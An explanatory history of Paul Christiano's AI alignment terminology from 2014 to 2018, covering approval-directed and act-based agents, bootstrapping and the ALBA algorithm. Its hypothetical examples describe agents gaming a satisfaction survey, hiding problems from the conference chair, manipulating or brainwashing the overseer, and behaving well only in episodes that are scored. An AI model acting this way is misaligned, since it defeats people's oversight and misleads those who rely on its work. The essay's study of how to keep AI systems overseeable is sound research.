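# From Approval-Directed and Act-Based Agents to Iterated Distillation and Amplification: How the Terms Changed, 2014–2018

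## The problem the essays addressed and where they appeared

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed way to train AI systems that people can still oversee once the systems are more capable than people. The computer scientist Paul Christiano developed it in a long series of blog essays from 2014 to 2018. Both names date from 2018. Before then, Christiano wrote about approval-directed agents, act-based agents, ALBA and capability amplification. Some of these terms referred to nearly the same idea, but others named something different, such as a property that a safe system should have or an open problem that one part of the method has to solve.

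### The oversight problem

Christiano began with the difficulty of delegating. In *The Steering Problem* (2014), he asked how a capable AI system should run an academic conference. Even if the system can read submissions, negotiate with hotels and answer email, someone still has to get it to run a good conference, and nobody can define exactly what that means.

In machine learning, a system's policy is the rule that determines what it does next from what it observes. For the conference system, the input might be a message from a speaker who wants to cancel, and the output a reply and a new timetable. Training adjusts the policy, usually through many small changes to the numbers inside a neural network, until the behaviour improves by some standard, and the difficulty is in choosing that standard.

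One standard is human example. In imitation learning, the trainers collect records of what successful organisers did and adjust the policy until it does the same in the same situations. Christiano objected that such a system cannot do better than the people it copies. He expected it to do worse in practice, unless the trainers could also convey which features of the organisers' work mattered and why.

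Reinforcement learning removes that ceiling. The system tries things out and from time to time receives a number, the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training typically looks for a policy with a high expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

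where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Human example appears nowhere in the formula, so the policy can come to use methods that no organiser has thought of. But the trainers now need a reward function, and "a good conference" is not one. The score on a satisfaction survey is. Christiano's comment was that "we'll get what we measure". A thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost of the conference, and a superficial one would produce a conference that does well on superficial measures. If the organisers hand out the survey at the closing dinner, the system will learn to spend the budget on the dinner.

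The problem is worse if the trained system is a goal-directed agent, which picks its actions by how well it expects their results to serve a goal. An agent whose goal is a high survey score has reason to leave unhappy attendees off the mailing list and to hide this from the conference chair, who might otherwise cancel the survey. In *Approval directed agents* (December 2014), Christiano warned that a badly specified goal can produce a system that is "actively opposed to" its users and has a motive to conceal the problem. Training an agent on a measure also doesn't guarantee that the measure becomes its goal. He wrote that agents that score well in tests may not keep pursuing the score elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximise their reproductive fitness.

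The natural fix is to replace the survey with a person's judgment. Christiano called this person the overseer, a word he also used for a person whom machines assist. The chair rates each decision the system proposes, and the ratings train the system. This works as long as the chair can tell a good decision from one that merely looks good. Once the system conducts thousands of negotiations at a time, or picks reviewers by statistical patterns that the chair cannot follow, the chair's rating becomes another measurable stand-in for what people want. In *capability amplification*, from October 2016, Christiano wrote that powerful systems should improve on human abilities, which rules out simple imitation, and on human judgment, which rules out taking only the actions that look good to humans. Waiting to see how decisions turn out does not help much either, because people often care about consequences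 over years or decades, which is too long to wait for a training signal.

The 2014 essay also stated the question more precisely. Suppose programmers have black boxes that match a capable, well-meaning person, Hugh, at well-defined tasks. One box, for instance, might assign probabilities to statements and never be predictably worse at it than Hugh. Can the programmers write a program that is as useful as Hugh? The program passes this test if any project that gets something done by consulting Hugh can be converted into one that uses the program, without much more time, computation or human labour and without serious new side effects. Christiano remarked that it is not obvious how to pass the test even with a box that runs any algorithm in a single step, which suggests that more computing power alone would not be enough.

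Christiano wanted solutions that would keep working far beyond human ability. He required that the systems work towards their owner's interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems that anyone could build from the same abilities. The second condition has an economic reason. Programmers could probably use Hugh-level black boxes to build autonomous corporations that maximise growth, since growth is easy to define, and these could displace conventional competitors. Christiano argued that if people can build effective machines only for aims they can define precisely, the world may fill up with machines that make bigger factories and better widgets but serve nothing that anyone values for its own sake. A safe method that is much weaker or more expensive than the unsafe one would not prevent this.

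Some years later Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Christiano why a system with the wrong aims would be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was quite a good one, but he imagined ten bad employees for every human, together doing nearly all the important thinking. People who noticed that things were going badly would have nobody comparably efficient to give the work to, and the systems could stop them from taking it back. His rough guess was that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. The argument depends heavily on the premise that machines will come to do most cognitive work, and for somebody who rejects that premise, the conference example is still an ordinary management problem.

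### Christiano and his blog

Christiano wrote most of the essays before he worked at an AI company. In 2017 he finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from data. He then joined OpenAI to do alignment research and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

The essays came out on Medium, a general blogging site, under the title "AI Control", Christiano's name for the whole subject at the time. He posted the December 2014 essay there as an experiment, because Medium let readers comment on single sentences. The blog later moved to a site called AI Alignment. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, supported the work. The posts were working notes, and Christiano called them "speculations" in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index to copies of 41 of the essays on Arbital,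 a wiki-like site for explaining technical subjects.

Most people now encounter the essays in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence that Christiano (2018) began compiling in late October 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and on its larger sister site LessWrong. It has 23 posts, a few of them by other people, including Ajeya Cotra's summary, the title of which gave IDA its name. Christiano arranged the posts for teaching, from problem to intuition to scheme to open questions, so readers can infer little from their order about when they were written.

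### Original dates and reprint dates

LessWrong puts an essay's reprint date at the top of the page and its original publication date, if given at all, in a line at the foot. A citation copied from the top would use Christiano's user name, "paulfchristiano", and the year of the reprint. *The Steering Problem* would become paulfchristiano (2018), four years late. *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published on 29 January 2016, would also become paulfchristiano (2018), and *Capability amplification*, first published on 2 October 2016, would become paulfchristiano (2019).

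Errors this large can reverse the apparent order of events. Christiano published "Corrigibility" and "Benign model-free RL" in the first half of 2017, but *iterated amplification*, a listing of LessWrong posts on the subject, places them under November and December 2018. The same listing dates a link to Cotra's summary 5 March 2018 and a critique by Stuart Armstrong 27 March 2018, so Christiano appears to have explained the proposal more than half a year after Cotra summarised it and Armstrong criticised it.

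A wrong date can also make an opinion seem strange. Christiano ended his October 2016 essay on capability amplification by calling the problem less tractable than others he had described and unlikely to be a good direction for machine-learning researchers. In a comment on the January 2019 reprint, a reader named Liam Donovan reported being "very surprised" by this. The view would be strange for January 2019, because OpenAI had published a machine-learning paper on amplification that Christiano co-wrote three months earlier, but it was unremarkable in October 2016.

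The reprints also don't always keep the original wording. The reprint of *The Steering Problem* is an abridgement, and it still refers readers to a "section 3" and a "section 4" that Christiano cut. *Capability amplification* contains an undated addition that names his "current best proposal", a scheme he worked out after the first version. In the Arbital copy of the essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano argues that a black-box search, which tries out candidate agents and keeps those that behave well without looking inside them, probably cannot produce approval-directed agents. In a note before the same passage in the reprint, he withdraws that conclusion and says he hopes to publish follow-up work by the end of 2016. The November 2018 reprint therefore contains an argument from 2014 and a retraction from about 2016, and a reader who quotes the argument without the note will attribute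 to Christiano a view he had given up.

Christiano last edited the Arbital index on 2 February 2016. It includes the essay on HCH, then four days old, but has no entry for ALBA or capability amplification, so it seems to show the blog as it stood just before the new terms of 2016 appeared. The index also helps place essays whose copies have no date. *Act based agents*, for example, is listed there and so very probably dates from before February 2016.

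### Five kinds of name

Even correct dates don't show whether a new term replaced an old one. Christiano was sometimes looking for a label. When he introduced "act-based", he credited the word to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow writer on AI risk, and wrote that he would use it "unless I hear something better". But his terms also belong to different categories.

Some of the terms name a kind of agent, describing how the conference system chooses what to do, for example by predicting which action the chair would rate most highly. Others name a safety property, which a system may have or lack regardless of how its builders made it. ALBA is a specific algorithm for training the system. Capability amplification is a research problem that a person can work on for years without training anything. Iterated amplification is a framework, which Christiano described in the 2018 sequence as "a general outline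 into which we can substitute arbitrary algorithms" for its several parts.

A single project could involve all five. Its engineers might work within the framework of iterated amplification, choose ALBA as their algorithm, use it to train approval-directed agents, depend on a solution to capability amplification, and hope that the result is benign. No two of these terms mean the same thing, but lists of the vocabulary tend to obscure the differences. For example, the wiki page *Iterated amplification*, a reader's guide to Christiano's agenda, lists 28 entries under "Terminology" in a single column, without separating terms as different in kind as "benign", "ALBA" and "steering problem".

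The main terms, with the date at which each entered the essays in the sense that matters for this history, are these:

| Date | Term | Kind of thing it names |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | steering problem | research problem |
| December 2014 | approval-directed agent | kind of agent |
| December 2014 | bootstrapping | technique, later part of an algorithm |
| about 2015 | act-based agent | kind of agent |
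| January 2016 | HCH | idealised process, used as a definition |
| February 2016 | ALBA | algorithm |
| 2016 | benign | safety property |
| October 2016 | capability amplification | research problem |
| June 2017 | corrigible | safety property |
| March 2018 | iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) | framework |
| April 2018 | aligned | safety property |
| October 2018 | iterated amplification | framework |

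Bootstrapping and HCH fit the five categories only loosely. "Aligned" is also awkward, because Christiano had used the word with a different meaning for years before April 2018.

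## Approval-directed agents and act-based agents, 2014–2015

Christiano published his essay on approval-directed agents on 1 December 2014. He thought most work on AI safety assumed that capable machines would pursue goals, and focused on how to make those goals agreeable to people. He proposed instead a machine that chooses each action by estimating what its owner would think of it.

### Arthur and Hugh

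In the essay, Hugh is the owner and overseer of a machine called Arthur. Before every step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Since Arthur predicts these ratings, Hugh usually doesn't rate anything himself, and in Christiano's picture one Hugh can oversee a great many Arthurs without being present.

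About a year later, in the essay that survives as Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compared this design with a goal-directed one. Let U(o) measure how well an outcome o serves the goal, and let V(a) measure how good the overseer would consider an action a upon reflection. In slightly fuller notation than his, the two rules are:

- Goal-directed: take the action a with the highest E[U(o) | a].
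- Approval-directed: take the action a with the highest E[V(a)].

E stands for expected value, the probability-weighted average over everything the agent thinks possible. The outcome o appears only in the goal-directed rule. An approval-directed agent considers outcomes only to the extent that Hugh would consider them in his rating.

Suppose that the system running the conference has to deal with ten speakers who dislike their time slots. A goal-directed version wants a high score in the satisfaction survey. An approval-directed version predicts how the conference chair, in the role of Hugh, would rate each option on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers might look like this:

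| Option | Expected survey score, out of 10 | Expected rating from the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise and offer to swap slots | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Leave the ten speakers off the survey's mailing list | 8.5 | 0.05 |
| Move forty talks to fit a statistical pattern that the chair cannot follow | 7.9 | 0.4 |

The goal-directed version tampers with the mailing list, while the approval-directed version apologises. If somebody closes the mailing-list loophole, the goal-directed version moves the forty talks, and the attendees really are happier. The approval-directed version still apologises, so it misses an improvement that the chair cannot recognise.

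Christiano accepted this drawback. In *Approval directed agents* he wrote that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. This would be a handicap in chess, because Arthur would have to play the moves Hugh thinks are good even when other moves are better.

But the Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can be far more capable than the man on the beach. He can think about a single decision for longer than would be practical in reality, with powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate much smaller decisions. A chess program explores a tree of possible continuations, and Hugh might rate its choices about which branch to explore next without ever rating a move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second and each benefits from Hugh's careful thought, the resulting system can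 be much smarter than Hugh.

Despite this drawback, Arthur's failures are milder than a goal-directed agent's. Christiano imagined a Hugh so apathetic that he evaluates proposals only superficially. An agent that predicts this Hugh's ratings would do mediocre work, but it would have no reason to hide this, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of hiding it. Arthur also has no built-in reason to resist correction. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake, whereas Arthur will change its reasoning, or even its overseer, whenever Hugh would approve. Christiano described the overseer as changeable but the overseer's values as stable. Hugh's judgment is therefore the only safeguard, and he could lose control in a single step if he would approve of a new overseer he doesn't understand.

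### What the overseer has to know

Rating actions is easier for a person than rating outcomes. To judge a whole possible future, Hugh would have to assess billions of years and societies as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano thought nobody could do this without becoming a radically different and wiser person. But to rate an action well enough to guide Arthur, Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows.

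Christiano gave the example of a diamond in one of two boxes. Long enough reflection would reveal which box holds it, but Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to, given Arthur's evidence and the time Arthur has to think. If Hugh uses at least as much evidence and time as Arthur, an agent that predicts Hugh's opinion will choose as well as one that predicts the diamond's location. This condition is easy to meet for two boxes but very demanding for a system that has drawn its conclusions from millions of documents. Christiano considered one of the key questions for the field to be whether people with AI assistants could understand everything their AI systems "understand".

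Hugh also has to consider Arthur's uncertainty when rating actions. In another of the 2014 examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of a collapse at 1 per cent and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur crosses. These ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

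Christiano proposed two remedies and recommended using both. First, Hugh can rate actions by what Arthur had reason to believe, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Second, Hugh can make the ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose he gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for crossing a safe bridge, 1 for waiting at an unsafe one and 0.995 for waiting at a safe one. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur waits. The second remedy makes the approval-directed rule depend on outcomes again, because Hugh must put into his ratings much of what a goal-directed designer would have put into U.

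Christiano considered several kinds of system for turning approval into code. The easiest to use would assign a probability to any English sentence. For each action, the program would use these probabilities to predict how Hugh would rate the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano kept the time short because a Hugh who thought for centuries might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

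A harder case is a system that can only learn from examples. Here Arthur keeps a statistical model of approval for every action at every time step, takes the action with the highest predicted value, and updates the model whenever Hugh rates a past action. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. But it is the closest to ordinary machine learning, and by the time of *Abstract approval-direction* he preferred it.

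### Bootstrapping

Arthur can be very capable only if its overseer is very capable. On 21 December 2014 Christiano published a short follow-up, which proposed that such an overseer could come from bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. The new agent, also given plenty of time, can oversee one slightly smarter still, and the process continues until technology, rather than the overseer's ability, sets the limit.

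Christiano did this with a small change to the definition of approval. An action's rating is the one Hugh would give if somebody asked him to rate it and the action were not carried out. Hugh may consult Arthur before answering. That Arthur also chooses its actions by predicted approval, from a Hugh who can consult Arthur in turn. The definition therefore already contained an infinite regress close to the one that Christiano named HCH in 2016.

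Nobody has to compute the regress. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some probability that the program really does ask Hugh, and Arthur learns from the answers. An untrained Arthur is no help to Hugh, so the first ratings are Hugh's own. As Arthur improves, so does the pair, and later ratings come from a better overseer. If A₀ is the untrained agent and the process is cut into rounds, it runs:

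1. Hugh, with help from A₀, rates actions, and training on the ratings produces A₁.
2. Hugh, with help from A₁, rates actions, and training on the ratings produces A₂.
3. Hugh, with help from A₂, rates actions, and so on.

In 2018 terms, having A₁ help Hugh is amplification, and training A₂ on the pair's judgments is distillation. The central loop of IDA had therefore been published by the end of 2014. Christiano had already outlined it in the 1 December essay, where he suggested that Arthur could advise Hugh during oversight or oversee a more powerful successor, and that the overseer and the agent could grow in parallel.

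The division into rounds is a later reader's interpretation, however. In 2014 Christiano described a single agent that learns continuously, and he had no separate names for the two halves of the process. The first version he set out as an explicit algorithm was ALBA, in 2016. He also gave no argument in 2014 for the premise that extra time lets a weaker agent oversee a stronger one. The premise is plausible for a chess player who has an hour to check a move that a slightly better player made in a minute. It is much less plausible for someone who lacks a concept that the better player is using, since they may not learn it even with more time. Christiano later treated this as a research problem in its own right.

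### The wider class of act-based agents

By the end of 2015 Christiano had a broader term. The essay *Act based agents* has no date, but he and Yudkowsky were arguing about act-based agents in December of that year, so the word is at least that old. As the fuller copy on Arbital shows, he introduced it to cover three kinds of learning system he had recently discussed:

- Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of.
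- Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take.
- Narrow value learners take the action the user would prefer them to take.

When a speaker cancels, all three might send the same polite email, but they act differently in less routine cases. An imitation learner would not propose an ingenious replacement that would never have occurred to the chair, even if she would approve of it. If she often sends curt replies that lose her the goodwill she is trying to keep, a narrow value learner could infer that aim from her behaviour and write something warmer.

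All three serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning preferences about what to do next as a means to something else. Christiano thought this shared feature was the interesting one for AI control and deserved more attention than their differences. The label, which he took from Yudkowsky, was provisional.

He also argued that the shared feature makes such agents robust to error. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to see that killing the user is not something the user would approve of, order or prefer. An agent that somewhat misunderstands its user will still do things like ask what to do and refrain from manipulation, and these habits will help it understand the user better. Christiano described the right behaviour as lying in a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough and that all converge on the same place in the long run, so designers only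 have to land somewhere in it.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In Christiano's summary of his objection, a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but define utility in a slightly inhuman way. It could then take an irreversible action because it predicted that the user would approve. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction about a human being, so the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice the mistake. But he thought it was easy to predict that people generally won't endorse actions that kill them.

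Another commenter, Ryan Carey, raised what seems to be the better objection. If an agent draws its actions from roughly the range of things that people do, then actions near a good one will probably be good too, and the crater exists. But an agent that searches for the single highest-scoring action will favour strange actions whose scores are wrong, however few of them there are. On this view, the case for a crater is strongest for imitation learners and weaker for approval-directed agents, though Christiano had claimed it for the whole class.

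Act-based agents also share a drawback that Christiano called fundamental: they "only have as much foresight as the user". For the agents to act wisely, the user has to be wise and roughly the machines' intellectual peer. He thought this might be realistic because the user can draw on other act-based agents, take days over a decision that a machine makes in seconds, and delegate to trusted people, such as the engineers at a technology company. The arrangement had to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was at the time, by which point he expected all contemporary thinking about AI to be obsolete.

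### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The "narrow" in "narrow value learner" comes from a contrast Christiano drew in an essay preserved on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Value learning means inferring what people want, usually from what they do. An ambitious value learner infers preferences about the very long term. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months or years, it might pursue aims quite unlike its user's plans because it expected them to serve the user better. A narrow value learner infers goals such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct the user's mistakes, but only those the user would recognise as mistakes.

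Christiano had the impression that people working specifically on AI safety mostly had the ambitious project in mind, while researchers with more practical interests were mostly thinking of the narrow one. He considered the ambitious project very hard. It requires answers to questions people are uncertain or inconsistent about, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others or which kinds of creatures to care about. He did not see how to get those answers even with unlimited computing power.

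An obvious objection to the narrow project is that it would have machines correct users' slips when they could be making long-term plans far better than human ones. Christiano replied that some instrumental goals are narrow in his sense and still make full use of a machine's ingenuity. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A machine that pursued these goals well would not be at a great disadvantage against competitors, and whatever it acquired would remain in human hands. It could also remove errors from people's deliberation without knowing where the deliberation should end, and users who worked with such assistants could form more sophisticated plans of their own. Christiano acknowledged that his reply depends on the machine learning a sound concept of "meaningful control". Learning that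 concept is a smaller task than learning all of human value, but a mistake in it could do nearly as much harm.

He was less sure where narrow preferences end. In *Act based agents* he considered a machine that is choosing a move in chess. Its user may have preferences about:

- individual steps in the reasoning that produces the move;
- the move ("castling looks best to me");
- its consequences on the board, such as keeping a bishop;
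- the result of the game;
- the immediate effects of winning, such as respect for the user's research team;
- distant effects, such as a fulfilling life.

Many things change from the top of this list to the bottom, and Christiano could not tell which of them mattered, when errors stopped being harmless, or where learning became impractical. He was certain that act-based agents differed from traditional rational agents, which choose actions for their expected results, but he wrote that "it's not entirely clear what the key difference is". "Act-based" was therefore at first a name for three examples and a suspected common property, and the essay does not define it precisely enough to settle a new case.

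### The argument about genies

In Nick Bostrom's classification of advanced AI, a genie carries out orders and then waits for more, while a sovereign pursues long-term aims on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses "genie" for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. An older version of the page instead called a system a genie if it relied mainly on people to find the short-term strategies that achieve long-term value. Christiano commented that all act-based agents were probably genies by this definition, and that he didn't especially like the terminology.

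Yudkowsky thought that genies and act-based agents were different. With a genie, people do the long-range forecasting and give it short-term goals. An act-based agent would have to make those forecasts internally to predict which short-term strategies people would approve of. Christiano saw a much smaller difference, because both systems get their objectives from people, the genie by asking them and the act-based agent by predicting their answer.

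In the same exchange one of the two, apparently Yudkowsky, asked whether to write "act-based" instead of "approval-directed" from then on. Christiano answered that "act-based" was the more general term and included imitation learning and learning short-term preferences. If Yudkowsky did ask the question, he was already unsure whether "act-based", the term he had supplied, was a new name for the same idea.

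To make the comparison exact, Christiano described a way of turning any genie into an act-based agent, which he called a pseudo-genie. When the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability, and otherwise predicts the person's answer and acts as if it had received it. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. His stronger claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, an agent that believes it is inside a simulation where an adversary is about to replace the user.

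He preferred prediction because a pseudo-genie avoids nearly all the consultations that a genie requires. A genie needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision. If those people need advice from AI systems, and the advisers are also genies, each adviser needs people of its own. With five advisers per decision, three layers of advice would involve 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 consultations.

In a comment dated 31 December 2015, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that nothing else changed when the questions became hypothetical. He doubted the strong one, because a prediction can be obviously wrong to a person and still reasonable given the data. In his first example, only the human can see into ten barrels. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The machine predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls, and the human is appalled. In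 his second example, a person would make an important remark at least once in a hundred rounds of orders. Silence is the best prediction for any one round, but predicting silence for all hundred might be a disaster.

Yudkowsky expected that a machine could learn to make a burrito with few side effects long before it could predict what people would think of burrito-making by AI and its long-term impact on society. He wanted designers to work out properties like low impact themselves and to keep people available for checks, while Christiano wanted the machine to learn these properties. In a related discussion on Arbital, Christiano explained that an act-based agent ordered to paint all the cars pink would take the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. In judging a step, the user would consider both success at painting cars and large side effects. Christiano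 said that which of these considerations would be hard to learn was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late, since a simple system could learn a concept perfectly in tests that left out the situation that mattered.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's underlying disagreement was about the effects of errors. Yudkowsky compared safe AI to a space shuttle, which one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy. Christiano expected poor predictions of people to cause mostly ordinary failures, and thought that only a special kind of error would make a machine pursue alien goals. The pseudo-genie argument doesn't settle this, because it begins with a genie that is already safe. Christiano described the argument as about one step in ten of the case for act-based agents.

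### Whether maximising approval is still maximising

Yudkowsky's main objection in the genie exchange applies to approval-directed agents in particular. He expected any precise design to seek out a proposal that the user would approve but that would kill them. The machine would have predicted the approval correctly, and the user would have been wrong to give it. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several versions of this doubt. An approval-directed agent still takes the highest-scoring action, so if maximising a survey score leads to tampering with the survey, maximising approval ought to lead to tampering with Hugh.

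Part of the answer lies in how the rule compares actions. Christiano gave readers of the first essay a small example. Suppose that action X, if Arthur takes it, makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but that Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X. Say the ratings without any interference are 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y. An agent that wants a high rating for whatever it does will compare 0.7, the inflated rating for X, with 0.6 and choose X. Arthur asks which action has the higher expected rating, given its present belief about what will happen. If p is the probability that Arthur will take X, the expected ratings are

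- X: 0.5 + 0.2p
- Y: 0.6 + 0.2p

and Y wins for every value of p. Inflating all the ratings gains Arthur nothing, because the inflation raises both sides of the comparison.

This protection has a gap. Suppose action X would brainwash Hugh into rating X at 1 and doing nothing at 0, when he would otherwise give the opposite ratings. Let p be the probability Arthur assigns to brainwashing Hugh. The expected rating of X is then p, and that of doing nothing is 1 − p. If Arthur believes it will probably brainwash Hugh, brainwashing him becomes the approved action, so the belief is self-fulfilling. The bootstrapping definition closes this gap because Hugh rates the action instead of seeing it carried out, but he must still read a description of it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano acknowledged that training would favour actions whose descriptions alone distort the reader's judgment,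 and that some researchers considered this a fatal flaw.

Christiano's deeper reply was to apply the rule to the agent's internal reasoning as well. Arthur has to do a good deal of thinking to predict Hugh's ratings, and if it chooses each calculation because it helps with the prediction, it has an internal goal after all. Christiano proposed that Arthur instead choose each calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. An agent that merely maximises approval might look for a wording that gets the conference chair to sign a contract without reading it. An internally approval-directed agent would not start looking, because the chair would disapprove of the search.

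An approval-directed agent can't consult its model of Hugh before every internal step, because consulting the model itself requires such steps. Its processor has to carry out some operations, such as moving a number from one register to another, because they are the next instruction. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed agents also rest on simple instructions and rules of thumb, which somebody chose because they tended to serve the goal. In an approval-directed agent, the rules of thumb would be ones that tended to produce approved behaviour.

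The reply changes what "approval-directed" means. Christiano noted that an agent built from parts that Hugh oversees differs from an agent that Hugh oversees as a whole, because the assembled system may make decisions too subtle for him to understand. He welcomed this difference because it could allow a chess program to play better than Hugh. But such a program no longer follows the original rule of taking the move that Hugh would rate highest. The 2014 essay thus used "approval-directed" for both a rule about an agent's visible actions and a rule about its internal steps, and following one can lead to different moves than following the other.

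It is also uncertain whether anyone could build the internal version. *Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two standards for an agent's internal decisions. Under one, every internal decision is chosen for its effect on V(a), the approval of the final action a. Under the other, each internal decision i has its own approval function Vᵢ, which ranks possible internal steps as V ranks actions. Christiano preferred separate functions where designers could manage them, though he didn't think the single standard disastrous. Training neural networks seems to favour the single standard, because backpropagation adjusts every part of the network to reduce the error in its output. Christiano suggested that backpropagation could be a crude way of supplying each Vᵢ, but if it is too crude, the parts end up optimized for the final score.

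A system trained this way might therefore search for weaknesses in Hugh even though Hugh would have disapproved of the search. Rice also recorded the worry that the best way to predict a person may be to create goal-pursuing processes inside the agent, which could eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around them. In 2014 Christiano had asked whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and had called this probably the most important follow-up question. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

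By late 2015 Christiano was putting more weight on the practical advantage that people could train approval-directed agents on real human ratings with existing methods. In his words, this moved the idea from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today". But Hugh's long reflection could then no longer be hypothetical, because somebody had to carry it out to produce the training data, perhaps in a week of work with existing AI systems. Christiano did not know whether a week of assisted thought would leave a person well enough informed to judge what the next system proposed.

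## ALBA, 2016: an explicit algorithm with amplification and distillation steps

In February 2016 Christiano published *ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI*, whose acronym stands for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization". The essay turned the bootstrapping idea of December 2014 into a procedure with separate rounds that each train a new agent. It also addressed who would do the long thinking needed to rate a capable agent's actions, which the earlier essays had left open. In ALBA a human does this only in the first round. In each later round, the agent from the previous round does it, with more time to think.

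### Two rounds of the algorithm

ALBA has two series of agents. The A agents are fast, and the B agents are slow and serve as overseers. The superscripts count rounds and are not powers. B⁰ is a human. In each round n:

- Bⁿ⁻¹ gives rewards for a learner's actions, and reinforcement learning on those rewards produces Aⁿ. A constant, cⁿ, limits how capable the learner may become.
- Bⁿ is Aⁿ run for many steps in a row, with an external memory that it can read and write.

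Suppose B⁰ is the conference chair and the task is to reply to speakers who cancel. In the first round, a learner drafts replies, the chair scores each one between 0 and 1, and training continues until the replies score well. The resulting agent, A¹, writes a reply in one second that would take the chair ten minutes. Its replies are usually a little worse than the chair's because c¹ keeps its ability below human level.

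A¹ then works on a single cancellation for 1,000 steps, and this longer process is B¹. In the first step, A¹ might write a list of questions into the memory, such as which people on the waiting list work on a similar topic. In later steps it works through the questions one at a time, records the answers and compares drafts. A¹ can carry out every step, but the final reply may be better than any it could produce in one step.

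In the second round, B¹ replaces the chair. A new learner proposes replies, B¹ spends 1,000 steps scoring each one, and training produces A², which has a higher limit, c². If all goes well, A² does in one second roughly what B¹ does in 17 minutes. Running A² for 1,000 steps with a memory gives B², which can train A³.

The gains multiply from round to round. If training lost nothing, a step of A² would equal 1,000 steps of A¹, so the 1,000 steps of B² would equal a million steps of A¹. Real training would lose much of this gain, because a fast learner cannot absorb everything a long deliberation produces.

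Each learner tries to maximise only the score for its present action, which corresponds to setting the discount factor γ to 0 in ordinary reinforcement learning. If rⁿ(a) is the score that Bⁿ⁻¹ would give to action a, then Aⁿ takes the action with the highest expected score, E[rⁿ(a)]. This is the approval-directed rule with a machine in Hugh's place. Aⁿ does not trade a low score now for a high one later, so any foresight has to come from the overseer's scores.

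*ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems*, a critique, points out that when information has to last from one episode (a separately scored stretch of work) to the next, the overseer must reward the learner for storing the right things. A robot can keep all its photographs, but no system can keep the results of all possible computations, because it would have to run them all first. What is worth storing may also depend on how a particular learner thinks, much as one student's notes may be of little use to another preparing for the same exam. The critique allows that the overseers could solve this gradually, since each has to choose only for a slightly stronger learner. It still calls the choice of what to store one of the "most magic" parts of ALBA, and a good guess at where most of the alignment problem might be hidden.

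### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning and the cost of oversight

If B¹ needs 1,000 steps to score one step of the learner's work, scoring every step would make training take about a thousand times as much computation. Christiano had required safe systems to be nearly as efficient as unsafe ones, so the overseer could score only a small sample of the steps.

ALBA therefore needs semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives a reward in only some episodes but has to perform well in all of them. The name comes from a similar problem in classification, where a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unscored episodes can still teach the learner how its environment works and which visible signs usually accompany a high score. In the conference system, one sign might be a thank-you message from the speaker. The learner has to treat the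 message only as evidence about the score. If it pursues thank-you messages for their own sake, they create the same problem as the satisfaction survey. The learner also must not be able to tell in advance which episodes the overseer will score, or it could behave well only in those.

In March 2017 Christiano put rough numbers on this. He added the slowdown from safer training to the cost of oversight, which he calculated by multiplying the share of the agent's actions that the overseer scores by the overseer's cost relative to the agent's. He said he would be happy with

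10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%

In this example the overseer is a thousand times as expensive as the agent but scores only one action in 10,000.

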